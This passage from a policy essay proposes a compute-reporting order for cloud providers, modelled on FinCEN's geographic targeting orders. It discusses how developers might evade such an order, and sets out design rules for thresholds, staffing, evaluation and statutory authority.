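| Divides it equally among four providers | 3 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes, in four reports |
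| Uses four shell companies at one provider | 3 × 10²⁵ | Only if the provider links them | Yes, under four names |
| Divides it equally among 15 providers | 8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Improves an existing model instead | 5 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Trains on its own chips | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | No | No |

The order helps most when a developer divides the work into a few large parts. The agency would receive four reports with similar dates and could check whether the same people owned the customers, which no provider could do alone. Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information about suspicious customers, but warned that US antitrust law might restrict sharing between competitors. Sending the reports to one agency avoids most of that problem.

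A developer could hide this run by splitting it between two providers under the permanent trigger, but would need at least 12 under the order, each with suitable clusters to spare. Splitting a run is also technically harder than splitting a courier's $45,000, because the parts of a training run have to keep exchanging results. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, found that developers could feasibly divide a run among many small sites, though at a higher cost, and recommended that governments require owners to register their clusters.

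The order does little about developers who start from someone else's model. Ansari cites a list of ways to reach frontier capabilities below a training threshold, including reusing components of existing models and expanding a smaller model into a larger one. A threshold low enough to catch all of these methods would also cover many ordinary customers.

### Where computing differs from cash

Novedades' customers in San Diego could avoid the border order by driving five minutes, and a cloud customer may only have to choose another region from a menu. An order covering only data centres in Virginia would mostly move training to Ohio, so the hypothetical order covers all of a provider's sites. Large customers can't move immediately, though, because clusters of thousands of linked chips are scarce and usually have to be reserved in advance.

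Moving to a foreign provider is the more serious problem, because a US agency has little power over a foreign company with data centres abroad, except through the American chips inside them. The November export rule shows how this kind of displacement leads a government to cover more places. Along with restricting remote access, the Commerce Department added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because it worried about diversion, according to Morrison Foerster.

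Customers could also buy their own chips. *Cloud Wars* (Blue and Shankar, 2024) criticised Biden's order for overlooking malicious developers' alternatives to the cloud. But buying costs much more upfront. At an assumed $30,000 each, 3,200 H100s would cost $96 million, excluding a building and electricity, compared with $14 million to rent them for 90 days. The buyer could resell or reuse the chips, so the true difference is smaller. A purchase that size would also leave records with the seller that could be found, much as customs officers could find cash in a suitcase.

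In other ways, computing is easier to target. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported that most AI development took place on rented chips, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled most of the data centres outside China that could train large models. A large cloud company has less reason to falsify its records than New York's remittance agents had, and more to lose if it does. But it still has conflicts of interest, since it might earn $14 million or more from the customer it has to report, and some cloud companies train models that compete with their customers'.

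*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the US, EU and British approaches all relied on figures from developers, with no independent technical way to verify them. The agency could also use providers' usage records to check these figures, much as investigators in New York compared two sets of records. This would not work when a developer such as Google trains on its own chips.

The agency would know much less about ordinary computing use than the New York planners knew about ordinary remittances. Egan and Heim expected most cloud customers to be either far below a frontier threshold or well above it, so its exact level would matter less. But they wrote in 2023, and nobody seems to have published the actual distribution of customers' use. Developers with moderate budgets may since have begun using amounts close to the threshold.

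The evidence against setting the threshold very low is better. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the computing power needed for harmful uses of small AI models with that needed for common business and academic work. It found that lowering thresholds enough to block the harmful uses would disrupt much of the ordinary work. A single academic experiment could use enough computing power to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. For harms like these, a lower trigger would produce many reports without helping the agency tell harmful uses from ordinary work.

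Confidentiality matters to both the companies and the agency. A compute order would mostly collect information about companies, not about people sending money home. But knowing that a start-up has rented 3,200 chips until June may reveal its plans to competitors, and some providers sell services designed so that they can't see a customer's data. The agency may also want to hide its interest, because if only three companies rent out the kind of cluster it names, suspects could learn from a published order that investigators have noticed them.

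### Design rules from the financial orders

The agency should put its evidence in writing before it chooses the settings. According to GAO, FinCEN staff prepare an internal memo for each order and renewal that sets out the problem, the scope and the expected effects. The border order showed the risk of being unable to prove that the memo was finished first. In the hypothetical case, the evidence concerns developers who hide behind other companies. If most of them rent through resellers, the agency should start with resellers and leave out large cloud providers.

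The agency could set its threshold at one and a half times the top of the usual range, as New York's planners did. To find that range, it could ask providers for anonymous totals of the computing power their training customers used over the previous 180 days. If nearly all used less than 6 × 10²⁴ operations, 10²⁵ would be a sensible threshold. A threshold that dozens of university groups and small companies exceeded would repeat the mistake of the $200 border order.

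A compute order also needs a plan for the obvious substitutes. An order that covered large clouds but not resellers would have a gap like the wire-transfer loophole in the first home-purchase orders. For substitutes outside the order, officials would ask chip sellers about unusually large purchases and foreign governments about large new rentals, starting on the day the order takes effect. These checks would play the same role as New York's officers at airports.

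Staffing should be manageable. If an engineer and an investigator each spent two weeks on every report, 20 reports would take 80 working weeks, or about three full-time staff for six months, a tenth of what New York needed. But the agency would need people who understand training clusters, and should have them in place before the first report arrives. FinCEN was slow to tell investigators about its home-purchase data and to examine title insurers. A compute regulator could examine every large provider during the first term. Egan and Heim write that banks largely ignored cash reporting until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, after which reports rose sharply.

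The agency should also plan its evaluation before the order begins, which FinCEN failed to do for home purchases. Providers have records from before the order, so the agency could have them preserve totals for customers below the threshold and for clusters outside the order, then check whether training moved there. With 20 customers or fewer, changes in the totals would often be due to chance, so the agency should also record, for each report, whether it already knew about the customer and what it did next.

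A compute order should be harder to renew than the orders on home purchases were. Routine renewal would be even less suitable for AI, since training compute doubles during a single term at the growth rate Heim and Koessler estimated. Congress could allow one renewal, then require the agency either to let the order expire or to propose a permanent rule. The agency should publish the order's results before public comment on that rule closes, which the Treasury failed to do with its Dominican orders.

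All of this needs a statute that clearly covers it. Section 5326 would probably be a weak substitute. It covers nonfinancial businesses and, since 2017, any transfer of funds, so FinCEN could argue that it can already make cloud companies report every payment above $10 million for renting chips. But dollars are a poor measure of computing power, the order would have to serve the purposes of the Bank Secrecy Act, and the border rulings suggest that courts would object to an order covering a whole class of businesses. Egan and Heim suggested an executive order instead, but a later president can revoke one, as Trump did with Biden's.

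A new law should say whether an order can cover every provider of a given type without public comment, what the agency must find first, how long the order can last and who can see the reports. The government can already act faster on foreign customers through export rules. The Commerce Department put its November export rule into effect the day it was published and is taking comments until 19 January 2027.
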